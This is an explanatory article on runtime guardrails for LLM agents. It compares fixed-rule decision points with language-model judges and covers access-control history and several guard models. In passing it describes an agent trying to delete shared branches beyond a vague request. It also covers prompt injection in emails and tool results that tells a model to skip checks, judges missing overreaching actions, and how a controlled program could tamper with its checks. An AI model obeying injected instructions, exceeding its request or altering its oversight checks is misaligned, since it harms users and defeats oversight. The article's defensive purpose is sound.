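# Separating policy, evidence and enforcement in runtime guardrails for LLM systems

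## What a runtime guardrail does and how its work can be divided

A runtime guardrail is software that checks a language model's inputs, outputs or proposed actions while the system runs, and that can stop or change them. It does three jobs. First, it gathers evidence, which is the facts, labels and scores about a request. Second, it decides whether the request is permissible by applying a policy, which states what is allowed, what is forbidden and what should go to a person, given the evidence. Third, it enforces the decision, for example by withholding an action or removing text.

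Designers disagree over how far to separate these jobs. Some would let one model both weigh the facts and apply the policy. Others want models to supply only evidence and fixed rules to make the decision. Both approaches face the objection from computer security that the separation protects nothing if the program being controlled can alter the part that enforces the policy.

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text; by itself it cannot send a message or delete a file. An LLM application is a program that sends text to an LLM and uses the reply. The application is an agent when the replies determine what the program does at each step. The harness is the program that runs the agent. It passes text to the model and executes the tool calls that the model proposes. A tool call is a structured request to run a function, a command or an external service, in which the model gives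 the tool's name and arguments. A guardrail on actions works after the model writes a tool call and before the harness executes it, when the call has not yet had any effect.

### One email, checked two ways

Suppose a travel agency gives its staff an assistant that can send email. An employee asks it to confirm a booking with a hotel. The model drafts a message with the guest's name, date of birth and passport number, and proposes a tool call to send it to the hotel's address. The agency's policy is that no message containing personal data may go to an unapproved recipient.

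The harness does not run the call at once. It hands the call to the enforcement point, the component through which an action must pass and which carries out the verdict. Two pieces of evidence come in. A detector, here a classifier trained to recognise personal data, reads the body of the message and returns a score of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. A lookup in the agency's table of approved recipients does not find the hotel. The decision point, which is the component that applies the policy to the evidence and returns a verdict, holds the policy as a rule that a machine can evaluate:

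deny if *s* ≥ 0.7 and *r* ∉ *A*

where *s* is the detector's score, *r* the recipient and *A* the set of approved recipients. Since 0.83 is above 0.7 and the hotel is not in *A*, the verdict is deny. The enforcement point does not dispatch the call, the mail server never receives anything, and the model gets back a notice of refusal. A careful design also writes a decision record, a log entry that states the verdict, the policy version and the evidence behind it.

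The rule only approximates the agency's policy. The policy concerns messages that contain personal data, but the rule applies to messages that score 0.7 or more on one detector. A harmless message may score 0.75 and a damaging one 0.4, and the rule will get both wrong even when it works as written. The lookup is firmer evidence because the address is either in the table or not, though the table may be out of date. Some designs also collect provenance, a record of where a value came from and what influenced it. For example, it would show whether the employee typed the hotel's address or the model took it from a web page.

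A programmer could write the whole check as one function inside the email tool:

```
def send_email(to, body):
    if detector(body) >= 0.7 and to not in APPROVED:
        return "refused"
    mail_server.send(to, body)
```

In the divided version, the harness runs something like this for each tool call:

```
evidence = gather(call)               # score 0.83, recipient not approved
verdict  = decide(policy, evidence)   # deny
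if verdict == "permit":
    dispatch(call)
```

The hotel email meets the same fate either way. The two versions come apart when somebody changes something.

Suppose the agency finds that the guardrail blocks too many harmless messages and wants to raise the threshold to 0.9. With the single function, a programmer has to edit the email tool's code and release it again, while with the divided version someone edits one number in a policy file. The agency can also use the decision records to check how the new threshold would have affected last month's traffic, without running the detector again. The hotel email, for example, has a stored score of 0.83, so the new threshold would have let it through. A single function also allows this check if it is written to log its scores.

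Replacing the detector is more awkward. Suppose a new detector is better on average but scores the hotel email at 0.62. The message now goes out, although nobody has changed the policy. The decision point still receives a number between 0 and 1, but that number no longer means the same thing, and a threshold of 0.7 makes sense only for the detector it was chosen for. The agency could have the evidence side turn scores into labels such as "probably personal data" and write the policy in terms of labels. But that would move the choice of cutoff, and therefore of how much risk to accept, out of the policy and into the evidence. The single function has a modest advantage here because the detector and threshold sit on the same line, where a programmer who changes one will probably notice the other.

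Then the agency adds a tool that shares documents by link. The check inside `send_email` does not cover this tool, so someone has to remember to write another. In the divided version, the new call passes through the enforcement point like any other, provided that the harness routes every call that way. But the evidence code expects a message body and a recipient, and a shared link may have neither. The design therefore needs to specify whether a check that cannot finish fails closed, which blocks the action, or fails open, which allows it.

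The detector in this example is a simple guard model, meaning a language model or classifier that judges another model's inputs, outputs or actions. A more capable guard model could read the email along with a plain-English policy and return the verdict itself. One model would then handle both evidence and policy, and only enforcement would remain separate.

### The roles in access control

The names "decision point" and "enforcement point" come from access control, the part of computer security that governs who may do what to which resource. The roles are defined in the glossary of *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), which describes a language for writing access policies published by the standards body OASIS. A policy enforcement point requests decisions and enforces them. A policy decision point evaluates the applicable policy and makes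 the decision. A policy information point supplies the values of attributes, which are characteristics of the subject, resource, action or environment. According to the glossary, the first two names come from joint work on network policy by two industry groups, and an ISO standard calls the same pair the "access decision function" and "access enforcement function".

| In the email example | Component | XACML role |
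|---|---|---|
| Detector and table of approved recipients | Source of evidence | Policy information point |
| Whoever writes the rule with its threshold of 0.7 | Author of the policy | Policy administration point |
| Code that compares 0.83 with 0.7 and returns "deny" | Decision point | Policy decision point |
| Code that withholds the call | Enforcement point | Policy enforcement point |

Several details of the XACML standard carry over to guardrails. An XACML decision can be Permit, Deny, NotApplicable or Indeterminate. A rule about email does not apply to a calendar entry, and an evaluation that lacks the detector's score may have no determinate result. A guardrail limited to "yes" and "no" has to treat each of these cases as one or the other. XACML distinguishes deny-biased from permit-biased enforcement points, which amounts to failing closed or failing open. A policy may also carry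 obligations, which are operations that the enforcement point should perform along with the decision. Writing the decision record could be one. For cases where several rules apply, the policy writer has to choose a combining algorithm. If the agency adds a rule that hotels may receive passport details for confirmed bookings, one rule permits the hotel email and another denies it. The email stays blocked under "deny-overrides" and goes out under "permit-overrides".

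In ordinary access control, an organisation already has most attributes on file, such as an employee's role or a document's owner. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification applies a similar division of roles to agents, where much of the evidence is of a different kind, such as a classifier's guess of 0.83. A classifier and a staff directory both fit the definition of "a source of attribute values", and nothing in the roles themselves distinguishes a guess from a recorded fact.

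### Policy and mechanism

These roles build on an older idea, the separation of policy from mechanism, which was first meant to make systems flexible. *The Nucleus of a Multiprogramming System* (Brinch Hansen, 1970) describes the operating software that the Danish firm Regnecentralen developed for its RC 4000 computer. Most operating systems of the time assumed a single way of working, such as batch processing or real-time scheduling, and users who needed another often found the system hopeless to modify. The RC 4000 software had a small nucleus with complete control of input and output, storage protection and interrupts, but "no built-in strategy". Programs above the nucleus scheduled work and allocated resources, and an installation could replace them while the machine ran.

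He used "strategy" for what later authors call "policy", and the nucleus itself enforced a few policy rules. A process could give its children only a subset of its own resources, and could start, stop and remove only its own children and their descendants. Some policy nearly always remains in the mechanism. The email harness also contains some, since somebody decided that tool calls go through the check and that, for example, the model's private notes do not.

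Four years later, Wulf, Cohen and colleagues (1974), in *HYDRA*, listed "separation of mechanism and policy" among the principles of an operating-system kernel for a multiprocessor at Carnegie Mellon, and credited Brinch Hansen with the argument for it. Their reason was again flexibility, because the separation leaves complex decisions to the designer of the higher-level system, who ought to make them. They also applied the separation to security, treating protection as a mechanism and security as a policy. They therefore left the notion of an object's "owner" out of the kernel, where it would have ruled out certain kinds of secure system.

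Hydra's kernel provided capabilities, each of which is a reference to an object together with a set of rights over it. A program that holds a capability may use the object only in the ways those rights allow. When a program calls a procedure, the kernel checks the capabilities the caller supplies against a template of what the procedure expects. The kernel creates the procedure's execution environment only if the rights are adequate. Programs cannot forge capabilities, because only the kernel can manipulate them.

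The kernel's exclusive control over capabilities does a different job from the separation of mechanism and policy, although the same paper describes both. The separation lets a designer change the rules without rewriting the kernel, while the exclusive control stops a program from giving itself rights. The travel agency gets the first benefit when it moves its threshold into a policy file, but it has not yet done anything to get the second.

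### The reference monitor

A panel advising the United States Air Force was concerned with the second benefit, because the Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), starts from a malicious user who has legitimate access to the machine and can write programs for it. A barrier around the building can't stop such a user, so the defence has to lie in whatever controls the execution of programs.

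The report's central proposal is the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. One can picture the list as a matrix with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and entries such as "read" or "write" in the cells. The hardware and software that implement the reference monitor must together meet three requirements.

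It must be tamper-proof, because nobody can get security from a check that the program under control is able to alter. It must also run every time. Anderson's reason for this goes beyond the obvious one: if the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves. The later term for that apparatus is the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must behave correctly for its security claim to hold. In the travel agency, a document tool that skips the enforcement point joins the trusted computing base, whatever its author intended. Finally, the mechanism must be small enough for analysis and testing that is demonstrably complete, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases. The panel put little weight on testing by attack. When a "tiger team" of hired attackers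 breaks in, it has found a flaw, but when it fails, the security of the system is simply unknown. (None of the known teams had failed.)

The report applies the requirements to a real machine, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware had a bounds register that confined a user's program to its own area of memory, somewhat like a reference monitor. However, programs needed the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the bounds check suspended, so the check did not always run. If the supervisor itself is counted as the reference monitor, it has to be small enough to verify, but with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. Several penetration exercises had also succeeded, which showed that the system was not tamperproof. The same argument applies to a guardrail inside a large harness. The harness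 is either subject to the check or part of it, and if it is part of the check, somebody has to verify the whole harness.

The companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), also separates policy from enforcement. An authorization mechanism represents what each user may access, and the reference validation mechanism holds running programs to those limits. The report places both inside a protected core it calls the security kernel, so a user's program cannot edit the policy. The programs that administrators use to update authorizations probably go in the kernel too.

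*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) turned the requirement that the check always run into a general design principle called complete mediation, which says that the system must check every access to every object for authority. For a guardrail, this means that every relevant action must pass the enforcement point. The paper also recommends basing decisions on permission rather than exclusion, which can change the outcome of the email rule when evidence is missing. "Deny if *s* ≥ 0.7 and *r* ∉ *A*, otherwise permit" and "permit if *s* < 0.7 or *r* ∈ *A*, otherwise deny" agree on every email for which both pieces of evidence exist. But suppose that the detector crashes on a message to an unapproved address, and that a condition with a missing score counts as unmet. The first rule then permits the message because its condition for denial is not fully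 met, while the second denies it because neither condition for permission is met.

The panel assumed that the system had positively identified its users, and the machine could look up the objects and types of access, so its monitor did not have to interpret a file's contents. Guardrails for language models can't rely on looking up facts in this way. The email guardrail has to estimate whether a paragraph contains personal data, and even a flawless reference monitor would let through the message scored 0.62 and stop the one scored 0.83, whether or not those scores were accurate.

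### Logical and protective separation

Separation can mean two things here. Logical separation means that the jobs are in different modules with defined interfaces between them. Protective separation means that one module cannot alter another, which logical separation does not guarantee.

The travel agency could put its evidence code, policy and enforcement code in three files with clean interfaces and give each to a different team. If all three load into the same process as the harness and its tools, a faulty or hostile tool can generally still overwrite the threshold, the stored score or the function that returns the verdict, because the interfaces constrain only code that follows them. Tamper resistance is a stronger property than this modular separation. It means that the controlled program cannot alter the policy, the evidence, the decision code or the enforcer. Systems usually achieve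 it through isolation, a boundary such as a separate process, kernel or virtual machine that stops one component from reading or changing another. Other methods include the inlined monitor, whose checks sit inside the program they control.

Protective separation can also exist without logical separation. The agency could keep the single `send_email` function, including its threshold, and move it to a mail gateway on another machine, where only the gateway holds the password to the mail server. The agent could then no longer change the policy, although changing it would be as clumsy for the agency as before.

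These arrangements may be hard to tell apart from outside, because a decision record that reads "deny, score 0.83" looks the same whether it comes from an isolated gateway or from a process in which the agent could have written the line itself. An attestation is a signed statement, usually rooted in hardware, of which code is running. It can reduce doubt about what is running, but the code may still be incorrect.

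The older literature uses the term "protected subsystem" for a module whose interface the machine enforces. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines it as a collection of procedures and data in a domain of its own, where outside programs cannot touch the data and can call the procedures only at designated entry points. *Paths Not Taken* (Boebert, 2025), a tutorial on secure hardware, moves from logical to enforced separation within a single design, a hypothetical machine called the Guard that exists only to run defensive software. Boebert first divides the Guard into layers to make it easier to understand, which is logical separation. He then adds mechanisms that enforce the layers, which a diagram of the layers would not show. Each segment of memory has a descriptor that lists, layer by layer, whether code may read, write or execute it. Every memory access goes through a descriptor, and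 a violation triggers a handler that can alert the administrators and halt the machine.

Boebert also gives a practical reason for keeping security software separate from applications. Security software has to change quickly when new attacks appear, while large application platforms decay unless people update them slowly and carefully. If the two share a platform, either the security software changes too slowly or the applications change too quickly.

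His design also forbids any element of the Guard from depending on one of lower assurance, meaning one that has had less testing and analysis. The email guardrail breaks this rule even with its enforcer on a separate machine, because its decision point, a comparison that anyone can verify in a minute, depends on a classifier that can't be verified that way.

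## The view that one model should weigh the evidence and apply the policy

The travel agency's rule compares a detector's score with a threshold, but its staff would probably judge the hotel email differently. They would allow a hotel to receive a guest's passport number for a confirmed booking, but object if the email also listed the passport numbers of the guest's colleagues staying elsewhere. To write this as a fixed rule, the agency would need a field for whether the booking is confirmed, another for whether the recipient is the hotel in that booking, and a way to match each passport number to a guest. Someone has to foresee the need for each of these facts and build a component to extract it. A capable language model can instead read the email, the booking and a plain-English policy, and decide the case much as an employee would.

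Beyond convenience, the argument for using one model is that which facts matter depends on which clause applies. A component that summarises the email before anyone consults the policy may discard a fact needed to apply it. For example, a score of 0.83 indicates that the email probably contains personal data, but not whose data it is. A model that reads the policy and email together can look for the facts the relevant clause requires.

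### Moving the policy from the training data to the prompt

Older safety classifiers learn a policy only indirectly. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the usual method, in which people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a policy and developers train the classifier to reproduce the labels. The classifier never receives the policy itself, so developers have to retrain it when the policy changes.

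Some guard models fall between the old method and the new. Llama Guard 4 learned a list of harms in training and applies it by default, but developers can replace the categories and definitions in its prompt. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) did this to make the model judge posts by the rules of the social network Bluesky.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025, take a policy and some content, and return a conclusion with the reasoning behind it. They have no default list of harms to replace. A gaming forum could write a policy on posts about cheating in its game, which a general list would not cover. OpenAI recommends these models where harms are new or still changing, and where developers have too few examples to train a classifier. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, when it launches products. It often starts with a strict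 policy and adjusts the text as it learns about the risks, which takes less time than retraining.

There is some evidence that a fixed list works poorly in new settings. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) compared guard models on a benchmark of web agents' actions, each labelled by whether it broke a stated policy. It reported F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged cases that are real violations with the share of real violations that the model flags. Two guard models trained on fixed lists, ShieldGemma-9B and LlamaGuard3-8B, scored 34.72% and 59.52%. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024 that had the policy in its prompt, scored 87.77%. But the much smaller Qwen3-4B also had the policy and scored only 53.48%, so supplying the policy helps only if the model can apply it.

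Applying several policies at once is harder still. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test that counted an answer as correct only if the model classified the content correctly under every policy supplied. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b did this 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the general model OpenAI built it from. The share of correct individual judgements must be at least as high, since one wrong judgement makes the whole answer wrong. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform these models. A policy-reading model mainly gives developers the freedom to change the policy.

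### From prompt to verdict

Suppose the agency numbers its rules *p*₁ to *p*ₖ. A program puts the rules and the email in one prompt and sends it to the guard model. The model breaks the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in layers. In each layer, an operation called attention combines information from different tokens, so the model's processing of a passport number can depend on the clause about confirmed bookings. The model then generates a verdict, either immediately or after writing out some reasoning. In Li and colleagues' format, the verdict is "safe" or a string such as "unsafe, policy 2". An ordinary program extracts the verdict, and an enforcement point can act on it.

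Enforcement is still a separate job here, but the model decides without first recording the facts it drew from the evidence. Its reasoning text is a doubtful substitute for that record, though it may look like one when one line states that the booking is unconfirmed and another applies rule 2. OpenAI warns that the reasoning of its safeguard models can include invented content and language that doesn't reflect the policy they were asked to interpret.

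Several models work this way. DynaGuard applies rules that the user writes and can explain each violation. *DynaGuard* (2025) reports an experiment with IFEval, a test of instruction-following, in which the test's instructions served as policies the guard had not been trained on. When another model, Ministral-8B, broke an instruction, DynaGuard explained the violation and Ministral-8B tried again, which raised Ministral-8B's score to 63.8%. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard that also handles images and was trained on examples in which the same content has different labels under different rules. Such examples matter because a model trained with only one label for a piece of content can get the answer right without using the rules.

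### Language models as judges of agent actions

The same method now determines whether agents may act. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands and edits files on a programmer's machine. By default, it used to ask the user's permission first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and paid less attention as the number of requests grew. In auto mode, a language model handles the approvals instead.

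Fixed rules still settle the easy cases. Tools that only read files run without review, and so do edits inside the project directory, which the programmer can inspect and reverse later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the judge. Its prompt is a fixed template with three slots that the user can edit: which repositories and services to trust, which kinds of action to block, and which exceptions to allow. Anthropic writes the surrounding text, which explains how to work out what a command does and what the user has authorised. The policy is therefore written separately, but the judge interprets it.

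One of Anthropic's examples shows why it wanted a model for this. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code repository). The agent found branches on the shared server and tried to delete them. An allowlist can permit or forbid the delete command, but the right decision depends on whether the user meant the shared branches or only those on their own machine. Auto mode blocks the command because the request was vague and the deletion can't be undone.

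Anthropic also limits the judge's input to the user's messages and the proposed tool calls. It removes the agent's own prose, which might include arguments that an action is safe, and the results that tools return, which may contain a prompt injection (an instruction planted in a web page or file to redirect the model that reads it). As a result, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the judge can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up. But in Anthropic's tests, a judge that also read the prose and the tool results was worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

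The judge still let through 17% of a small set of 52 real cases of this kind. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had correctly identified the dangerous action but mistaken some earlier approval for consent. A better detector of dangerous commands would not have fixed these errors, because the judge had misapplied the policy.

Anthropic nevertheless made auto mode the default for several of its plans in August 2026. The main evidence in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is a study in which 1,053 paid testers answered permission requests while coding. The organisers replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. This is a company's test of its own product, and the testers had no code of their own at stake. It's good evidence that a model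 can catch more dangerous commands than a person who has already approved many requests, but the study didn't compare the judge with a set of fixed rules. Anthropic has since added "hard denies", such as a ban on sending secrets outside, that a user's request can't override. The judge applies these bans too, so each one still depends on the judge recognising the action.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI takes this approach, in the Auto-review mode of its coding agent Codex. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) says that many production harnesses use a language model to review commands. It accepts that such a judge can assess intent, but objects that the judge remains probabilistic and open to prompt injection, and so can't provide a formal guarantee.

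### Taking the threshold out of the model

Some designs hand part of the decision back to the operator. The OpenGuardrails platform, which Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, describe, accepts two settings with every request: a list of the categories of harm to look for, and a sensitivity threshold τ between 0 and 1. The guard model's first output token is either "safe" or "unsafe". Before choosing it, the model assigns each token a number called a logit, written *z*, and the platform converts the two logits into a probability:

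p(unsafe) = exp(*z*_unsafe) / (exp(*z*_safe) + exp(*z*_unsafe))

The guardrail blocks the content if the probability of "unsafe" is at least the threshold τ. If the logits are 2.0 for "unsafe" and 1.2 for "safe", the probability is about 0.69, so the guardrail blocks the content at a threshold of 0.5 but lets it through at 0.7.

The threshold is a part of the policy that sits entirely outside the model, since an administrator can change it without affecting the score. The list of categories is only partly outside. A bank can turn on the data leakage category and a fiction site can turn off politics, but the platform passes these choices to the model in its prompt, and the model determines what counts as political. Neither setting can express the agency's exception for confirmed bookings. The separation therefore covers how cautious to be and which subjects to check, but leaves most of the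 policy's meaning in the model.

Even a single number needs careful labelling. Wang and Li write that high sensitivity means acting on weaker signs of harm, which calls for a low threshold. Yet they label 0.3 "low" and 0.7 "high". An administrator who selects "high" could get the strictest setting or the most lenient one, depending on whether the word describes the sensitivity or the threshold.

### Reordering and deleting the rules

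An owner can control a guard model by editing its policy only if the model's verdicts follow the text. Li and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they shuffled the rules, which does not change the policy's meaning, and compared accuracy before and after. Second, they took content that broke a rule and deleted only that rule, so the verdict should have become "safe".

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Mean accuracy, reordered | Verdict became "safe" after deletion |
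|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.60% | 72.83% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 77.25% | 77.68% | 82% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.70% | 67.07% | – |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65% | 74.23% | 36% |

DynaGuard-8B, the only model in both tests trained specifically to apply user-written policies, lost 7.4 points when the order of the rules changed. GuardReasoner-3B gained more than six points, which is just as worrying because the order should make no difference. Qwen3-4B with reasoning had a stable average, but its verdicts on individual cases still varied, agreeing across orderings 89% of the time.

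The results of the deletions are more troubling for a policy owner. When the researchers removed the whole policy, the models mostly answered "safe", so they were using the text in some way. But when the other rules stayed in place, DynaGuard-8B usually kept flagging content that no remaining rule forbade. It was probably relying on learned patterns of what violations tend to look like. If the travel agency deleted its ban on sending passport numbers, a guard that behaved this way might keep blocking the hotel email, and a test on last month's traffic under the old policy would not have revealed the problem.

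When one model does both jobs, the policy influences the verdict, but nothing in the design ensures that it governs the verdict. By contrast, a fixed rule can be wrong about the facts, but deleting it removes its effect. The results don't show that every model that does both jobs fails this badly, since the models tested were small and written reasoning helped. Li and colleagues conclude that specialised training eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies, but their comparison doesn't establish this. DynaGuard has 8 billion parameters and the model beside it in the table has 4 billion, so DynaGuard can't have been trained from that model, and the training is not the only difference between them.

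Their own model, LPG, was trained to correct this fault. It considers the user's intent and then the relevant rules, and must give the numbers of the rules broken whenever it returns "unsafe". It performs the first two steps in ten internal vectors, which makes it faster than a model that reasons in text. The developers gave each training example a freshly sampled and shuffled list of rules so that the model could not rely on their order. LPG scored 96.85% on the benchmark used for the shuffling test, but it had trained on other examples from that collection. On a second benchmark, with shuffled lists and deleted rules, it scored 72.19%, only slightly above DynaGuard-8B's 71.82%. A reviewer can check the rule numbers, but they don't prove that the named rules produced the verdict.

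### TrustJev and the limits on evidence

LPG is meant to follow the policy more closely, but any part of its input can still affect any part of its judgement. *TrustJev* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the single model but restricts how the evidence can affect the verdict. Its example is a company that approves refunds of up to $5 automatically and sends larger requests to manual review. The customer's email states the amount, so the model has to read the email. If the customer asks for $200 and adds an instruction to skip the checks, the model should use the amount and disregard the instruction.

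TrustJev chooses among options that the application supplies, here "approve" and "manual review". The input contains the policy, the evidence and two copies of each option. An attention mask, which controls which parts of the input each token can use, lets the first copy attend to the policy but not the evidence, and the second copy attend to both. The mask also stops the policy's tokens from attending to the evidence, and it applies in every layer, so the evidence can't reach the first copy indirectly.

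From the protected side the model computes a policy score *a*ₖ for each option *k*, and an evidence budget β, which limits how far the evidence can move the scores. From the side that reads the email it computes an evidence score *e*ₖ. The final score is

*z*ₖ = *a*ₖ + β tanh(*e*ₖ − ē)

where ē is the average evidence score. The function tanh stays between −1 and 1, so the evidence can raise or lower an option by at most β. At worst, it lowers the leading option by β and raises a rival by β. If the policy scores put the leader ahead by more than 2β, no text in the evidence can change the decision. For example, suppose "manual review" has a policy score of 6 and "approve" has 1. With a budget of 2, the lead of 5 exceeds 4 and the decision is secure. With a budget of 3 it isn't.

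The model has to learn in training when evidence should count, because it can't learn this from the mask. When the policy alone settles the answer, the training objective rewards a lead of more than 2β in the policy scores. When the answer depends on facts, the objective pushes the policy scores towards a tie, so that the evidence can determine the decision. The model also trains on pairs of inputs. Some pairs differ only by an injected instruction, which should not change the decision, and others only by a fact that should change it.

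Xu and colleagues built a version of TrustJev with 0.6 billion parameters and compared it with 14 alternatives on three sets of tasks: granting access by a code, following instructions of different rank, and applying authorisation rules. They averaged accuracy on ordinary and attacked inputs using the harmonic mean, which penalises a model that does well on only one. TrustJev scored 90.11%, 99.44% and 99.46% respectively, beating the best alternative by 1.05, 0.57 and 0.87 points. These margins are small, but removing the mask lowered the score on the authorisation tasks by 4.28 points, which suggests that the isolation helps. TrustJev's lead was larger when each authorisation case faced 32 attacks. It answered all 32 correctly in 95.77% of cases, against 80.98% for the next best model.

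In a trial on security alerts from nearly ten subsidiaries of a company, TrustJev correctly classified 97.65% of the alerts to which the researchers had added misleading text. A pipeline that extracted facts and then applied fixed rules correctly classified only 61.63%, because the added text led it to extract the wrong facts. The pipeline took less than a hundredth of a millisecond per alert, which is too fast for a language model to have done the extraction. The result is therefore evidence against simple extraction code, but much weaker evidence against having a capable model supply facts to fixed rules.

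The guarantee can't cover any decision that has to depend on the evidence, including those in the refund workflow that the researchers use to introduce the method. Suppose TrustJev correctly makes different decisions on a $3 and a $200 refund request. The policy and the options are identical in the two cases, so the policy scores and the budget are too, and only the evidence can have changed the decision. The lead therefore can't have exceeded 2β. The researchers' measurements agree with this. The lead exceeded 2β for every test input that the policy alone could settle, and for none that needed facts.

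On the inputs that needed facts, TrustJev answered about 99% of the attacked cases correctly, but because of its training rather than the bound. An attacker who finds wording that resembles a relevant fact can still change the verdict, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed attacks don't establish robustness against an attacker who adapts to the model's responses. A customer who lies about the amount is outside their threat model, because the system is supposed to respond to the amount stated. The policy scores may also be wrong, in which case a large lead makes the wrong decision harder to change.

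## The view that models should supply evidence and fixed rules should decide

TrustJev limits how far a customer's email can push a model towards approving a refund. The company could instead let an ordinary program decide. The model would read the email and report only the amount requested, and the program would compare that amount with the $5 limit. A customer who asks for $200 and adds an instruction to skip the checks might still get the model to report $2. But the instruction could have no other effect, because the program accepts only a number.

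Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, object to designs in which the component that proposes an action also certifies it as permissible. That objection doesn't apply to a separate judge, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, but their other arguments apply to any judge. They want decisions that people can repeat, test and explain without relying on a model's account of itself.

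A fixed rule gives the same answer whenever the reported facts, the policy and the time of evaluation are the same. An auditor can load the policy version that was in force for a refund last year and reproduce both the decision and the rule behind it. The company can also test a higher limit on old requests, as the travel agency could with its stored scores. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend running this kind of test before any new policy goes live.

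The company could also rerun old requests through a judge with a revised prompt, but it would learn only about those requests. DynaGuard often kept flagging content after researchers deleted the rule against it, so the effect of editing a prompt is hard to predict. With fixed rules, some guarantees hold for every possible request. In VeriWeave Govern, for example, adding a permissive rule can never unblock an action that another rule prohibits. This follows from the order in which the program checks the rules, so no testing is needed to establish it.

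The division also suits large organisations, where the people responsible for a policy are rarely the people who maintain the software. A privacy officer can change a rule without waiting for the programmers. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a guardrail for small language models with this division. Whoever deploys it keeps the moderation rules and thresholds in configuration files, and can change those files and replace the language model independently of each other.

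If the model misreads the amount of a refund, the rule will still give the wrong answer. But the company can compare the recorded amount with the email, and a wrong amount is easier to correct than a fault somewhere in the model's judgement.

### Combining several detectors

Suppose an employee asks a company chatbot for a joke about a colleague, and the reply contains the colleague's name and a mildly hateful remark. OneShield, a guardrail that IBM has used internally since late 2023, would check the reply before the employee receives it. DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *OneShield* that a service called the orchestrator sends the text to several detectors at once, which work independently of one another.

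The detectors return different kinds of evidence. A classification detector returns a label for a sentence or passage, and the one for hateful and abusive language also gives a confidence score for each sentence. An extractor looks for 13 types of personal information and returns a list of the pieces of text it finds, each paired with its type. Here it pairs the colleague's name with the type "name". A comparison detector searches for matching passages in a reference collection, which may hold confidential documents that should not leak or trusted sources for checking facts. Here it finds no match.

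The orchestrator waits for the slowest detector, then sends all the findings to the Policy Manager, which can pass the text unchanged, block it, or mask parts of it. An example policy from DeLuca and colleagues allows a person's name and allows slightly edgy language, but forbids a name in a sentence with any detected hate. Under this policy, OneShield blocks the reply. Neither detector could have applied the policy alone. A developer could train one detector to recognise hateful remarks about named people, but would need another for the next forbidden combination.

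The same findings can also lead to different actions in different places. European and Californian privacy laws define personal information differently, and a company can write a template for each without changing the extractor. However, OneShield does not fully separate decision from enforcement, because its Policy Manager both chooses the action and edits the text.

A policy can also compensate for a weak detector. IBM and Red Hat run InstructLab, an open-source project where volunteers contribute training data for language models. In a test on InstructLab data, OneShield's self-harm detector caught every real case, but only about a third of the texts it flagged were real cases. A policy of blocking every flagged text would mostly have blocked harmless ones. InstructLab instead used OneShield's findings to hold contributions until a person had checked them. OneShield flagged 8.25% of more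 than 1,200 contributions as possible violations of the project's code of conduct, and the reviewers confirmed them. DeLuca and colleagues report the accuracy of individual detectors but no test of the policies that combine them.

### Missing evidence and unknown actions

VeriWeave Govern is for agents whose actions may require documents that may be missing, out of date or forged. Suppose an agent proposes to install a new version of a company's website on its live servers. The request reaches VeriWeave as named fields for the actor, operation, resource, purpose, context, evidence and time. As evidence, the agent submits an approved change ticket, test results and a plan for undoing the change.

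A verifier gives each document a trust score between 0 and 1, based on features such as the authority of its source, its signature and whether it is current. VeriWeave accepts a document only if its score reaches a threshold, which was 0.76 in the experiments. A rule can require particular types of document, and each requirement needs an accepted document of that type. Ten weak documents therefore can't add up to one missing approval. The trust score never authorises anything by itself. The program then applies this procedure:

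```
if any matching rule says deny:         deny
else if any matching rule says review,
     or required evidence is missing,
     or no rule matches:                review
else:                                   allow
```

All three documents for the website pass the check, but the rule for changes to live servers requires review, so the request goes to a queue for the staff responsible for such changes. The documents show that the preparations are complete, but not that a responsible person has accepted the risk. An operation that no rule covers would also go to a person. If the agent proposed to send secret data outside the company, the request would match both a prohibition and a rule requiring review, and the prohibition would take precedence.

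A fixed order of rules need not be so cautious. SAFESHIELD's first check passes any request that matches a list of harmless patterns, even if Llama Prompt Guard 2, a detector of attempts to manipulate a model, flags it. Zhou and colleagues included the list to reduce needless blocking. A reviewer who disagrees with that choice can find it in the description of the rules and reverse it.

Because of how VeriWeave handles missing documents, an agent can't gain permission by withholding one. But the rules also depend on the context fields. If another system has wrongly labelled secret data as public, the rule against sending secrets doesn't apply, whatever the order of the rules.

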